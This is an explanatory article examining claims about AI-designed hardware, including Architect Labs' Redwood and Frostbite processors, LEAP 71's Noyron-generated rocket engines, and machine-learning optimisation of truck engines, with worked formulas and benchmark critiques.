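In under two weeks, the AI system turned the two architects' specification into a performance model, the RTL, the tests, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. According to *Redwood*, nobody intervened in that work. After the specification changed, the system could regenerate and recheck the hardware in under 48 hours. Architect Labs' 48-hour figure excludes tests of the whole chip, which depend on the speed of commercial tools.

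A smaller version called Redwood Nano works on an FPGA at 250 MHz. It runs versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with billions of parameters, for one user at a time. Architect Labs demonstrated it live at the Design Automation Conference, a large industry event. Running these models is the strongest evidence for the Redwood design, because a language model performs billions of calculations for each word and many kinds of hardware fault would quickly turn its output into nonsense.

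Architect Labs also reports that its tests reached at least 95% coverage on every block and that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercised, and functional coverage is the share of listed situations that they reached. Neither measures whether the design is correct. For example, if the system misread the specification and rounded down instead of to the nearest number in both a circuit and its test, the test would pass with full coverage. Small rounding errors might not be obvious in a language model's answers either.

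### Redwood's projected lead over Nvidia's Jetson

Architect Labs compares Redwood with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. The company measured the Jetson's speed and power while it ran AI models. It then took measurements from the FPGA and estimated how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it in an 8-nanometer process, the same class as the Jetson's. It estimates that Redwood would have 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput at 1.9 times lower power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt.

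Only the Jetson's figures were measured on a finished chip. Redwood's are projected from the number of clock cycles it needs on an FPGA and from an assumed clock rate, power draw and memory system.

Memory could matter most. To generate each token, a language model serving one user has to read nearly all of its parameters from memory, so its speed has an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

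A model with 3 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes. The 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano can read 68 gigabytes per second in its original configuration, which limits it to about 45 tokens per second. Any chip with the same memory has the same limit, however good its arithmetic circuits are. Redwood could generate text 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson only if it had faster memory, used a more compressed model or was compared with a Jetson running well below its limit. More efficient circuits would still use less power and process prompts faster.

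The Jetson is also an aging product. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced the Orin Nano 2 in the same week as Redwood's announcement, for release in the first half of 2027. Nvidia promises that it will have twice the inference performance of the Orin Nano Super, an upgraded version of the current device, and use 40% less power at equal performance, which would be about 1.7 times the performance per watt (1 / 0.6). If both companies' projections hold and Architect Labs used the Super as its baseline, Redwood would still be about twice as efficient as the new Jetson but no longer faster.

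Matthew Guthaus of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said a key problem was that no chip had been manufactured, according to 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Guthaus also warned that AI can make silly mistakes and needs close supervision. Hao Zheng of the University of Central Florida called the design speed impressive but said that several other startups and established companies such as Synopsys also use AI to design chips faster.

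Architect Labs' chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, replied that the system finds its own errors without depending on people. That is a weak answer to Guthaus, since a system may repeat its misunderstanding when it checks its own work. Hussain plans to have TSMC manufacture Redwood but hasn't set a date, because the AI is still improving the design. TSMC's process would differ from the Samsung process used in the projection, so the finished chip might not test that projection directly. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair.

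The company also used a Qwen model running on Redwood to help design the next version, and describes this as an early step toward AI that improves its own hardware. This design work doesn't affect the comparison with the Jetson.

### Computing with interaction nets

Architect Labs' agents, not people, chose Frostbite's architecture. They decided to build a general-purpose processor around interaction nets, a way of computing that the French logician Yves Lafont introduced in 1990.

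A conventional program is a list of instructions that read and write shared memory. Two instructions can run at the same time only if neither affects the other's data, and the processor often can't determine this in advance. Fast cores use a lot of circuitry and power to check for these conflicts. Chips with several cores also have to keep the cores' copies of the data consistent.

An interaction net represents a program as a graph. Every node has several connection points, called ports, one of which is its principal port. Two nodes can react only if their principal ports connect to each other, and a rule then replaces the pair with new nodes. Because each node has only one principal port, it can belong to only one such pair at a time. The hardware can therefore rewrite all the pairs at once, or in any order, and get the same result.

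Addition is a simple example. Let Z stand for zero and S for "one more than", so that 2 is S(S(Z)). An Add node has its principal port facing the first number, and its other ports connect to the second number and to the result. It needs two rules:

Add(S(x), y) → S(Add(x, y))

Add(Z, y) → y

The first rule moves one S from the first number to the result, and the second ends the addition when nothing is left to move. Adding 2 and 1 takes three rewrites:

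Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)) → S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))) → S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))) → S(S(S(Z)))

In a sum such as (2 + 1) + (1 + 1), several additions can run at the same time. The outer addition can start as soon as 2 + 1 produces its first S, before either inner sum is complete.

| Step | Rewrites | Additions that advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 1 and 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Both inner additions and the outer one |
| 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 and the outer addition |
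| 4 | 1 | The outer addition |
| 5 | 1 | The outer addition |

The sum takes nine rewrites but only five steps. Architect Labs gives a more realistic example, a program that places five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. It needs 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of dependent rewrites is 262 steps. On average, about 12 rewrites are ready at each step (3,183 / 262).

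Hardware can use this only if it has enough units. If W is the total number of rewrites, D is the length of the longest chain and p is the number of units that each do one rewrite per step, then

steps ≥ the larger of W / p and D

The queens program needs at least 796 steps with four units and at least about 262 with 12. Adding more units hardly lowers that minimum.

Interaction nets also have drawbacks. An ordinary processor adds 2 and 1 with a single instruction, so practical versions of interaction nets use binary numbers instead of chains of S. Each value can also be used only once, so a program that needs a number twice has to copy it explicitly. But this means no two parts of the program share data, so the hardware can keep each value in a small memory close to where the program uses it. That can save much of the power and area that large caches use in a conventional chip.

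Programs in which each step depends on the one before gain the least. SHA-256, for example, computes a file's fingerprint in rounds, and each round needs the result of the previous one. Researchers built "dataflow" computers on a related idea in the 1970s and 1980s, but conventional processors overtook them.

### How the agents arrived at Frostbite

People at Architect Labs chose 25 test programs that represent five patterns of work. The company divided the programs into a search set for tuning and a held-out set.

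| Pattern | Search set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | 3 programs, including matrix multiplication | 3, including image convolution |
| Rounds of parallel work | 2, including the Fourier transform | 5, including finite element analysis |
| Long chains | 2, including SHA-256 | 2, including Huffman coding |
| Branches that depend on the data | 1, reading JSON files | 2, including LZ4 decompression |
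| Recursion | 2, including merge sort | 3, including quicksort |

The agents read research papers and benchmarks, wrote simple Python models of possible designs and narrowed the options to one concept. Architect Labs says the agents had "zero architectural priors", but much of their unusual idea already existed. The startup Tendrils Compute had developed Vine, a programming language that compiles to interaction nets, and had published an essay on why these nets suit hardware. The way the agents turned this idea into instructions, circuits and a layout is more likely to be new.

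The exploration ended with a 141-page document on the programming model, the supporting software and the main blocks of the chip. Architect Labs deleted it once the agents had written the first RTL, because many of its estimates were badly wrong. TechSpot describes some of the estimates as physically impossible. In ArchEval, agents also predicted performance poorly when they couldn't test their designs.

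After that, groups of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. The company wrote the model in ASL, a specification language it developed so that the agents wouldn't have to interpret ambiguous English. The agents rejected 21 of the 58 ideas they considered, which suggests that testing on the model could reveal when an idea didn't work.

Nobody had requested work stealing, one of the features that survived. Frostbite consists of small processing units called tiles, and an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbor. If no neighbor has work to spare, the idle tile powers down. Programmers have long used work stealing to share tasks between processor cores, and a group at MIT popularized it in the 1990s with a system called Cilk. Frostbite does it in hardware. The method suits interaction nets because a tile can move a rewrite to another tile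 without changing the result.

### Where the 4.59 comes from

Architect Labs compared a cluster of four Frostbite tiles with an existing processor core that it won't name for legal reasons. The two are similar in size. Faisal gives the cluster's area as 0.792 square millimeters, including its share of the third-level cache, and the core's as 0.895. Across the 25 programs, Frostbite's performance per watt ranged from 1.15 to 23.12 times the core's.

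The 4.59 is a geometric mean, the type of average that ArchAgent also used. It follows from the separate averages of 6.02 for the 10 tuning programs and 3.83 for the 15 held-out ones:

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) = 4.59

Without the program at 23.12, the other 24 would still average about 4.29, so one exceptional program doesn't explain the result. The held-out figure of 3.83 is the better estimate for new programs. Some of the drop from 6.02 may come from tuning, but the two sets also have different mixes of work. Programs with many independent pieces, which should suit Frostbite well, make up 30% of the search set and 20% of the held-out set.

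Even the held-out programs came from the company, and some resemble programs in the search set. Quicksort and merge sort, for example, both sort a list by splitting it into parts. Architect Labs also ran the Fourier transform, radix sort and LU programs on problems 64 times smaller than those in SPLASH-2, the benchmark they come from, because the normal sizes would have made the search too slow. Small problems are more likely to fit in Frostbite's local memories. A processor can be much less efficient once its data no longer fits, so results at full size could be quite different.

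Faisal also reports that Frostbite has 8.77 times the core's performance per unit of area. If this average covers the same programs and uses the areas above, Frostbite's speed would be 8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895, or about 7.8 times the core's, and its power would be 7.8 / 4.59, or about 1.7 times the core's. Frostbite would then be faster and smaller than the core but would draw more power.

### A small rival and modeled power

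The unnamed in-order core can start two instructions per cycle. TechSpot compares it to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks. Such cores are efficient, so beating one by a factor of nearly four on new programs would be a substantial achievement. But many of these programs can also run efficiently on other hardware. Matrix multiplication and image convolution, for example, run well on a graphics processor or on a core with wide vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. An efficiency record would require a comparison with the best alternative for each program. And because the company hasn't named the core it used, other researchers can't rerun the comparison or check whether the core's software was well optimized.

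Frostbite's power figures also come from models. The agents' design reached 800 MHz in synthesis but only 500 MHz after layout, when the tools could account for the real wires. A low clock rate isn't necessarily a weakness in an efficient chip, because it may allow a lower voltage, which saves power in any design. If the reference core ran at a higher voltage to reach a higher clock rate, slowing it down and lowering its voltage would reduce Frostbite's lead.

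The power model may also have errors, and it is probably based on less data for an unfamiliar architecture than for a conventional core. An error of 20 or 30% wouldn't reverse a lead of 3.83, but it could reverse the result for programs where Frostbite barely wins. Architect Labs says matching its figures to real chips would take several rounds of manufacturing.

Software is a separate obstacle. Programs compiled for Intel, AMD or Arm processors can't run on Frostbite, and programmers currently have to write for it in Vine, a language that resembles Rust. Architect Labs argues that Vine programs look ordinary and expose their parallel work automatically. Even if that is true, someone would still have to rewrite an operating system, its libraries and decades of applications, or build compilers that can translate them. VerCore is much less ambitious, but existing RISC-V compilers support it.

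Architect Labs plans to put Frostbite on an FPGA and let anyone run programs on it. Outsiders could then run full-size programs that the company didn't choose and count the cycles. Checking the performance per watt would still require a finished chip.

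## Rocket engines generated by LEAP 71's Noyron

Nobody has manufactured Frostbite yet, but LEAP 71, a startup in Dubai, has been firing rocket engines designed by its software since June 2024. A 3D printer can make a small metal engine in days, while a new processor takes much longer to manufacture. Most of the engines that LEAP 71 has described worked on the first attempt. The company hasn't shown that any of them performs better than the best engines designed by people.

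### What limits a rocket engine

A liquid rocket engine burns fuel with an oxidizer, usually liquid oxygen, that the rocket carries. Pumps or pressurized tanks push both liquids through an injector, a plate with many small openings, into the combustion chamber. The mixture burns there at around 3,000°C. The hot gas then speeds up through a narrow throat and expands in the nozzle.

The injector has to break up and mix the liquids quickly, because they spend only a few thousandths of a second in the chamber. Engineers measure how well the chamber burns them by its characteristic velocity, written c*:

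c* = p × A / ṁ

Here p is the chamber pressure, A is the area of the throat and ṁ is the mass of propellant used per second. Better burning produces a higher pressure from the same flow. Combustion efficiency is the measured c* divided by the ideal value for those propellants. The thrust coefficient, C = F / (p × A), describes how much thrust F the nozzle gets from that pressure. Together they determine the specific impulse:

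Isp = c* × C / g₀

A hypothetical methane engine has a chamber pressure of 50 bar (5 million pascals), a throat area of 26 square centimeters and a propellant flow of 7.5 kilograms per second. Its characteristic velocity is 5,000,000 × 0.0026 / 7.5, or 1,733 meters per second. If the ideal value is 1,850 meters per second, the combustion efficiency is 93.7%. With a thrust coefficient of 1.5, the engine produces 19.5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust and has a specific impulse of 265 seconds. At a combustion efficiency of 98%, its specific impulse would be 277 seconds.

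The rocket equation shows what those 12 seconds are worth:

change in speed = g₀ × Isp × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket stage that starts at 10,000 kilograms and gains 4,000 meters per second finishes at 2,147 kilograms with the first engine and 2,295 with the second. If the engines weigh the same, the stage can carry 148 kilograms more payload with the second.

Raising the chamber pressure also helps, because the gas can expand further before its pressure falls to that of the surrounding air. But the heat flowing into the walls increases roughly with the pressure to the power of 0.8, so doubling the pressure increases it by about 74%. Copper alloy walls melt at a little over 1,000°C, so engineers cool them by sending one or both propellants through channels in the walls before burning them, which is called regenerative cooling. Narrow channels make the liquid flow faster and cool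 the wall better, but pushing the liquid through them takes more pressure.

The best nozzle shape depends on the air pressure outside. Thrust is

F = ṁ × v + (pₑ − pₐ) × Aₑ

where v is the exhaust speed, pₑ is the pressure at the nozzle's exit, pₐ is the outside pressure and Aₑ is the exit area. If the invented engine's exit measures 200 square centimeters, it gains about 2 kN in space, and its specific impulse rises to 293 seconds. A longer bell-shaped nozzle would do better still in space, but at sea level the air could push the exhaust away from its walls.

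An aerospike nozzle avoids this compromise by letting the exhaust flow along the outside of a central spike. The surrounding air holds the exhaust in, and the exhaust spreads out as the rocket climbs and the air thins. The aerospike is therefore most useful for an engine that has to work at many altitudes. Its main drawback is that the spike sits in the hot exhaust and is difficult to cool.

### How Noyron produces a design

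LEAP 71 was founded in 2023 by Josefine Lissner, an aerospace engineer, and Lin Kayser, a software entrepreneur. Its design software, Noyron, starts from a short list of requirements. For the first engine, these included the propellants, thrust and chamber pressure, according to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024).

Written rules then determine the engine's dimensions. Such rules can use the formulas above, dividing the thrust by the chamber pressure and the thrust coefficient to get the throat area, then using the characteristic velocity to get the propellant flow. Noyron's rules also cover heat, manufacturing limits and practical matters such as machining. Lissner drew on her engineering knowledge and on information from 120 academic journals.

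Next, the software generates the shape using PicoGK, LEAP 71's open-source program for building 3D geometry. Engineers write code that calculates each cooling channel's position and width, whereas in ordinary design software they would draw the channel. The code can run again whenever the requirements change. In 2024, Lissner could generate an engine in about an hour on a MacBook Air. Noyron also outputs predicted performance and manufacturing instructions.

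LEAP 71 changed propellants two weeks before sending its first engine to be printed. It had planned to burn isopropyl alcohol with nitrous oxide, but its test site could supply kerosene and liquid oxygen. The team changed the inputs, and Noyron generated a new engine. *Test-firing my Noyron TKL-5 thruster* (Lissner, 2024) describes the new combination as much more demanding.

After each test, engineers compare the measured pressures and temperatures with Noyron's predictions and correct the rules. Engines generated later benefit from the corrected rules, even if they have a different size or shape.

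### Whether Noyron counts as AI

LEAP 71 promotes Noyron as "the first AI that builds machines", but Noyron works very differently from a language model. Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media in February 2026 that Noyron consists of algorithms, physics, logic and rules, and that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers define what they want and improve the rules if the result is wrong.

Kayser had earlier described Noyron somewhat differently, saying in Fast Company Middle East's *This AI can think like an engineer* that it uses machine learning, but not specifying which part learns. He also rejected the label "parametric CAD", meaning drawings that adjust when someone changes a dimension, because Noyron includes physics and makes design decisions.

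Others have been more cautious about the AI label. Hackaday's *Generatively Designed Aerospike Test Fired* (2025) calls the software a "computational physics model". The University of Sheffield, which helped with the first engine, put "AI designed" in quotation marks in its announcement.

Noyron is AI in an older sense of the term, from when written rules were a central part of the field. In the 1980s, for example, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an "expert system" called XCON, with thousands of rules, to work out which parts a customer's order needed. Whether Noyron's output is repeatable doesn't settle whether it counts as AI, since a trained neural network can also be set up to give the same answer every time.

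PrefixRL and USC's radio-chip program found new shapes by searching, but LEAP 71 hasn't described a search of that kind for Noyron. If Noyron mainly applies the rules people gave it, it can do so faster and more consistently than an engineer, but its engines will probably perform only about as well as those rules allow.

### The first engine, June 2024

LEAP 71 tested its first engine on June 14, 2024, at Westcott in England. The German company AMCM had printed it from a copper alloy in two parts, and the University of Sheffield had machined it. Airborne Engineering carried out the firing at the test stands it runs there. The engine was designed for 5 kN of thrust, enough for the small final stage of an orbital rocket.

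The cooling channels were only 0.8 millimeters wide at their narrowest, and nobody had scanned them for leftover metal powder. When the engineers put the chamber in an ultrasonic bath, the liquid turned yellow and metal shavings floated out. Shavings can block a channel, and cutting fluid can ignite on contact with liquid oxygen.

Before lighting the engine, the team pushed gas through it to check the flow. The target was 0.67 kilograms per second, but the first run reached 0.583 at 24 bar, with the valve fully open. A second run reached 0.654 at 15 bar. Pressure loss grows roughly with the square of the flow, so if both readings represent the loss across the engine, its resistance fell by about half between the runs. That fits the engineers' suspicion that the first run had cleared debris. They also suspected that the rough printed surfaces had slowed the flow, and LEAP 71 later changed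 the channel shapes that Noyron produces.

The first burn lasted 3.5 seconds and used 1.8 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of kerosene, less than the intended 2.3. The second used the intended ratio and lasted 12 seconds, until the propellant ran out. An inspection afterward found no damage. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) confirms that the engine ran at 5 kN of thrust, so LEAP 71 isn't the only source for this result.

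According to TCT Magazine, the engine reached a steady state, "meaning it can be operated for as long as needed". A steady temperature suggests the cooling worked, but a 12-second test is too short to show endurance.

Noyron generated the engine's geometry automatically, but experienced people had helped write the rules it used, so the phrase "without human intervention" understates their influence. The University of Sheffield reports that its team gave Lissner practical feedback while she was developing the code, and credits that guidance for the engine working the first time.

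### From one engine to an aerospike

The June engine stayed cooler than expected, at about 140°C around the chamber. LEAP 71 updated Noyron's heat calculations and then tested a very different engine, because a similar one would have provided less new information. This is a sensible way to improve general design software, but a performance record usually takes repeated refinement of one engine.

The new engine was a 5 kN aerospike, again burning kerosene and liquid oxygen. Liquid oxygen at about −200°C flowed down into the spike and back up through small channels beneath its surface, turning into gas on the way. Kerosene cooled the outer wall of the ring-shaped chamber. Aconity3D, a spin-off of the German research institute Fraunhofer ILT, printed the engine in one piece. Fraunhofer ILT heat-treated it to give the copper alloy the necessary strength and conductivity, according to the institute's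 *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine*.

The aerospike worked on its first attempt on December 18, 2024, at Airborne Engineering's site. But a problem with the oxygen flow made it run hotter than intended, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*. LEAP 71 decided not to risk more runs and planned to cut the engine in half to inspect it. The company also successfully fired three bell-nozzle engines on the other days of the four-day campaign.

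LEAP 71 later fired 5 kN aerospikes again. Schwaar (2025), in *Aerospike alive!*, reports the company's statement that the engine weighs about as much as a bell-nozzle engine and is significantly more efficient, but gives no figures. An aerospike's main advantage is its performance across altitudes, which a ground-level firing can't measure. A fair test would compare it, at several outside pressures, with a good bell-nozzle engine that has the same propellants and chamber pressure.

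Engineers had built aerospikes long before Noyron. Rocketdyne tested large ones around 2000 for NASA's X-33, an experimental spaceplane that never flew. In 2021, the Spanish company Pangea Aerospace fired a 3D-printed aerospike with 20 kN of thrust that burned methane and liquid oxygen. Fraunhofer IWS's *First Successful Test of a Generatively Manufactured Aerospike Engine* describes another printed aerospike, built by a European group to burn kerosene with hydrogen peroxide. In that title, "generatively manufactured" means 3D-printed, not designed by AI. Polaris, a German company, has fired an aerospike during an aircraft flight, but no aerospike has yet flown in space.

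### The two 20 kN methane engines

About 18 months after its first engine test, LEAP 71 announced that it had fired two engines four times as powerful, one with a bell nozzle and one with an aerospike. Both burned methane and liquid oxygen. Methane is harder to model than kerosene because its density changes more with temperature and pressure as it passes through the cooling channels.

TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports that both engines went from specification to first firing in under three weeks. That time includes printing, so it is more meaningful than the software's run time, but it excludes the years of work on Noyron. There is also no matched human project to compare it with, though Lissner has said that designing the first engine by traditional methods would have taken many months or even years.

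The bell-nozzle engine reached its intended pressure and thrust and ran steadily, with a combustion efficiency above 93%. LEAP 71 considers this a strong result for a first firing, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. The figure is modest compared with developed engines, which typically reach 92 to 99.5%. The measurement depends on the pressure and flow sensors and on the throat's size when hot, and the reports give no margin of error.

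The aerospike reached its full chamber pressure of 50 bar, but problems during startup limited it to a single burn. When an engine starts, the valves, igniter and cooling flow have to work in the right order within a fraction of a second. If too much propellant collects before it ignites, the pressure can rise sharply. Formulas for steady operation don't cover startup. LEAP 71 planned to add a new ignition system it had tested the same week.

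Kayser said in the February 2026 interview that LEAP 71 had tested a new engine every four weeks and that "each one worked". The methane aerospike worked in that it lit and reached full pressure, but it couldn't safely restart on the stand, so it wasn't ready for a customer. LEAP 71 made a narrower claim when it announced the methane tests, calling its kerosene engines "first-time-right" and saying that methane was close.

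In March 2026, The Exploration Company, a European spacecraft maker, licensed the rocket version of Noyron for five years to speed up its engine design. The company says in *TEC partners with LEAP71 to speed up next-generation rocket engine design* (2026) that it will use the software to generate the shapes of engine components and explore more designs. Its engineers will check the results with the company's usual analysis and tests.

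### The 200 kN and 2,000 kN engines

In spring 2025, LEAP 71 announced plans for two much larger engines, a 200 kN aerospike that it hoped to fire within 18 months and a 2,000 kN bell-nozzle engine due by 2029. The Chinese 3D printer manufacturer HBD has since printed the aerospike's one-meter-tall main structure in a single 289-hour run, succeeding on the first attempt.

The aerospike is meant for the upper stage of Oryx, a reusable spacecraft from Aspire Space, another company in the United Arab Emirates. Aspire Space (2026) said in March that test firings would start later in the year. By early December 2026, the 18-month target had passed and there was no public report of a test. Airborne Engineering's stands handle up to 40 kN, so LEAP 71 needs a different site for this engine.

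The larger aerospike is made of Inconel 718, a nickel alloy, instead of copper. Inconel stays strong at much higher temperatures but conducts heat poorly. The temperature difference across a wall is

ΔT = q × t / k

where q is the heat passing through each square meter, t is the wall's thickness and k is its conductivity. With 10 megawatts per square meter and a wall 1 millimeter thick, the difference is about 33°C in a copper alloy (k = 300) and 500°C in hot Inconel (k = 20). The successful copper engines therefore don't show that the Inconel one will stay cool enough. Its size is some help, because a larger engine has more propellant available to cool each square meter of wall.

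Pumps are a bigger step, because the small engines were thrust chambers and the test stand supplied their propellants under pressure. An orbital rocket's large engines normally need turbopumps, because tanks strong enough to supply that pressure would be too heavy. A turbopump's blades spin at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute, often with very cold liquid at one end and hot gas at the other. Kayser, quoted in Zawya's *LEAP 71 scales computational rocket engine development to meganewton class thrust*, lists seals, metal fatigue, startup and shutdown as critical problems that require practical testing.

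The 2,000 kN engine would use full-flow staged combustion, one of the most complex ways to drive the pumps. All of the fuel and oxidizer pass through two small burners, whose gas turns the turbines before it enters the main chamber. The American company Stoke Space first fired its full-flow engine in June 2024. Its chief executive, Andy Lapsa, told SpaceNews that much of the risk is in startup and shutdown. LEAP 71's much simpler methane aerospike had trouble at that stage.

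LEAP 71 plans to build simpler pump-driven engines first. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks* reports that the company expects hundreds or even thousands of tests over four years. Even if Noyron can produce a new design in minutes, testing will probably be most of the work on the larger engine.

### Comparison with the best human engines

SpaceX's Raptor 3 is a useful comparison because it also burns methane and liquid oxygen. The table compares it with the 20 kN bell-nozzle engine, using SpaceX's own figures for Raptor.

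| Measure | Noyron 20 kN engine | Raptor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber pressure | 50 bar, the level reported for its aerospike twin | About 350 bar |
| Specific impulse | Not reported | About 350 seconds |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | Not reported | About 184 |

The comparison is uneven, because Raptor has about 140 times the thrust and has had years of development. Even so, LEAP 71 hasn't reported enough figures to support a claim to a record. A thrust-to-weight figure for the Noyron engine would also need to include pumps, since Raptor's does.

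Rocket Lab's Rutherford is closer in size, with about 25 kN of thrust. It burns kerosene, has a specific impulse of 311 seconds and uses electric pumps. Rocket Lab has flown the engine since 2017 and 3D-prints its main parts, so small printed engines aren't new. To outperform Rutherford, LEAP 71 would need a complete engine with better measured performance, not only a chamber designed faster.

LEAP 71's first engine ran for 15.5 seconds in total, much less than an established engine can run in one test. ExecutiveGov's *Future SLS Rocket Engine Undergoes Hot Fire Testing at Stennis Space Center* reports that NASA ran an RS-25, the hydrogen engine of its Space Launch System, for 650 seconds at 113% of its rated power. A mission requires 500 seconds at 111%. The test was one of 12 to certify new manufacturing methods for an engine that had already flown for decades.

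Even an experimental engine, Astrobotic's Chakram, has run for much longer. Chakram is a rotating detonation engine, in which a supersonic combustion wave travels around a ring-shaped chamber. In theory, this gets more work from the same propellant. Its two prototypes each produced more than 4,000 pounds of thrust (about 18 kN), close to that of LEAP 71's methane engines. Astrobotic reports a continuous burn of 300 seconds and a total of more than 470 seconds over eight tests, with no visible damage.

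## Piston engines and gas turbines optimized in simulation

Piston engines and power-station turbines have had far more commercial development than rocket engines, and the best of them are already close to their practical limits. Machine learning has found settings that cut one truck engine's fuel use by nearly 2%, but only in simulation. AI doesn't appear to have designed any of the engines that hold efficiency records.

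### The ceiling for a piston engine

Engineers estimate the limit for a gasoline engine from the Otto cycle, an idealized engine with no friction and no heat loss. The piston compresses the gas, all the fuel burns in an instant, and the hot gas pushes the piston back. The efficiency of this cycle is

η = 1 − r^(1−γ)

The compression ratio, r, is the volume of the gas before compression divided by its volume afterward. The exponent depends on γ, which describes how much a gas heats up under compression. It is about 1.4 for cool air and closer to 1.3 for the hot mixture in an engine. For a compression ratio of 14, the limits are

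γ = 1.4: 1 − 14^(−0.4) = 65%

γ = 1.3: 1 − 14^(−0.3) = 55%

An engine that burns its fuel with a lot of extra air gets closer to the higher figure. Raising the compression ratio from 14 to 18 helps less, adding about 3 percentage points when γ is 1.3. In a gasoline engine, it also encourages knock, in which part of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. Diesel engines can use higher ratios because the fuel enters only near the end of compression. Some engines also expand the gas further than they compress it, which raises their limit above the formula's.

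Real engines fall short of their ideal efficiency for several reasons. Heat escapes into the cylinder walls and the piston. Burning takes time, so some of the fuel releases its heat when the piston is well on its way down. The exhaust valve opens while the gas could still do useful work. The engine also uses power to draw in air, push out exhaust, drive its oil and water pumps, and overcome friction. Suppose an engine with a limit of 55% gets 85% of the ideal work from its gas and then loses 8% of that work to friction and pumps. Its brake thermal efficiency is 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.92, or 43%.

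### Who holds the efficiency records

These are the highest recent figures for four types of engine or plant:

| Type | Efficiency | Holder | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine | 53.09% | Weichai, April 2024 | TÜV SÜD and a Chinese automotive test center |
| Gasoline engine in a production hybrid | 48.4% | Geely, April 2026 | Guinness World Records |
| Hydrogen piston engine | 46.8% | Weichai, June 2026 | Joint tests in Beijing and Weifang |
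| Combined-cycle power plant | 64.18% | Keadby 2, May 2024 | Guinness World Records |

Weichai, a Chinese engine maker, reached 50.23% thermal efficiency with a diesel engine in 2020 and has raised its own record three times since, most recently to 53.09%, according to Power Progress' *Weichai unveils diesel engine with 53.09% thermal efficiency* (2024). Two organizations certified the latest figure, according to the company's announcement, carried by PR Newswire (2024). Weichai calls it "intrinsic" efficiency, meaning that the engine has no extra equipment to recover exhaust heat. Engines on sale are less efficient. Thomas Reinhart of the Southwest Research Institute in Texas said that American production truck engines of about 11 liters reached 46 to 47% at their best operating point while meeting US emission limits, according to China Daily (2020).

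Geely's lead in gasoline engines is very small. Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker, reports a certified thermal efficiency of 48.09% for its Mach 1.5T engine, according to Guessing Headlights' *Move Over, Toyota*. That is 0.31 points below Geely's 48.4%, a gap too small for two laboratories with ordinary instruments to confirm. Internet Info Agency's *Geely Unveils Hybrid System with 48.4% Thermal Efficiency* (2026) gives the previous best for mass-produced engines as around 42%, which makes Geely's advance look much larger than it is. BYD's hybrid system had already reached 46.06%, according to newmobility.news' *Geely outclasses Toyota's hybrids with world record in thermal efficiency* (2026).

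Research engines can be more efficient than production ones. The Japanese science agency JST reports a thermal efficiency of 51.5% for a gasoline engine, achieved by combining the results of separate research projects. A company claiming the most efficient gasoline engine ever made would have to beat that figure rather than Geely's.

Geely's hybrid system uses AI to manage energy while the car is running. This can save fuel by keeping the engine near its best operating point, but it doesn't raise the efficiency at that point. Engine makers simulate their designs extensively and may use machine learning in that work without announcing it. The hydrogen figure comes from a Chinese national research program that Weichai leads, and Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the figure as the highest reported so far.

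A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. If the gas turbine converts a share g of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the steam turbine converts a share s of what remains, the plant's efficiency is

η = g + (1 − g) × s

If the gas turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine converts 37% of the remaining energy, the combined plant is 64.1% efficient, about the same as Keadby 2 in England. Energy Jobline's *SSE's power plant sets efficiency world record* lists Keadby 2's efficiency as 64.18% and its output as 849.45 megawatts.

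### A truck engine described by nine numbers

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed a machine-learning method for this kind of problem in the 2010s. Moiz and colleagues (2018), in *A Machine Learning–Genetic Algorithm (ML-GA) Approach*, applied it to the Cummins ISX15, a 14.9-liter truck engine. They simulated the engine running at 1,375 revolutions per minute and medium load on a gasoline-like fuel, ignited by compression as in a diesel engine.

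The team described each candidate with nine numbers, each limited to a set range. Five concern the injector: the number of holes, their total area, the spray angle, the fuel pressure and the moment when injection starts. The other four describe the gas in the cylinder when the intake valve closes: its temperature, pressure, swirl (how fast it rotates) and share of recirculated exhaust, which keeps the flame cooler and so reduces nitrogen oxides. The shape of the piston stayed the same.

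A flow simulation then predicted how each candidate would burn its fuel. To save time, it covered only a slice of the cylinder containing a single spray plume, and divided that slice into up to 500,000 cells. The chemistry included 48 substances and 152 reactions. Argonne had checked this model against measurements from the original engine. The team picked 2,048 combinations of the nine numbers at random and simulated them all on a supercomputer in about two weeks.

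Next, the team trained a surrogate model for each of five results: fuel use, soot, nitrogen oxides, peak pressure and how fast the pressure rises. Each surrogate blended the predictions of several types of machine-learning model, with more weight for those that did well on data left out of their training. A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, used the surrogates to evaluate about 35,000 designs in no more than ten minutes. It ranked the designs by

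score = 100 × (160 / fuel use − penalties)

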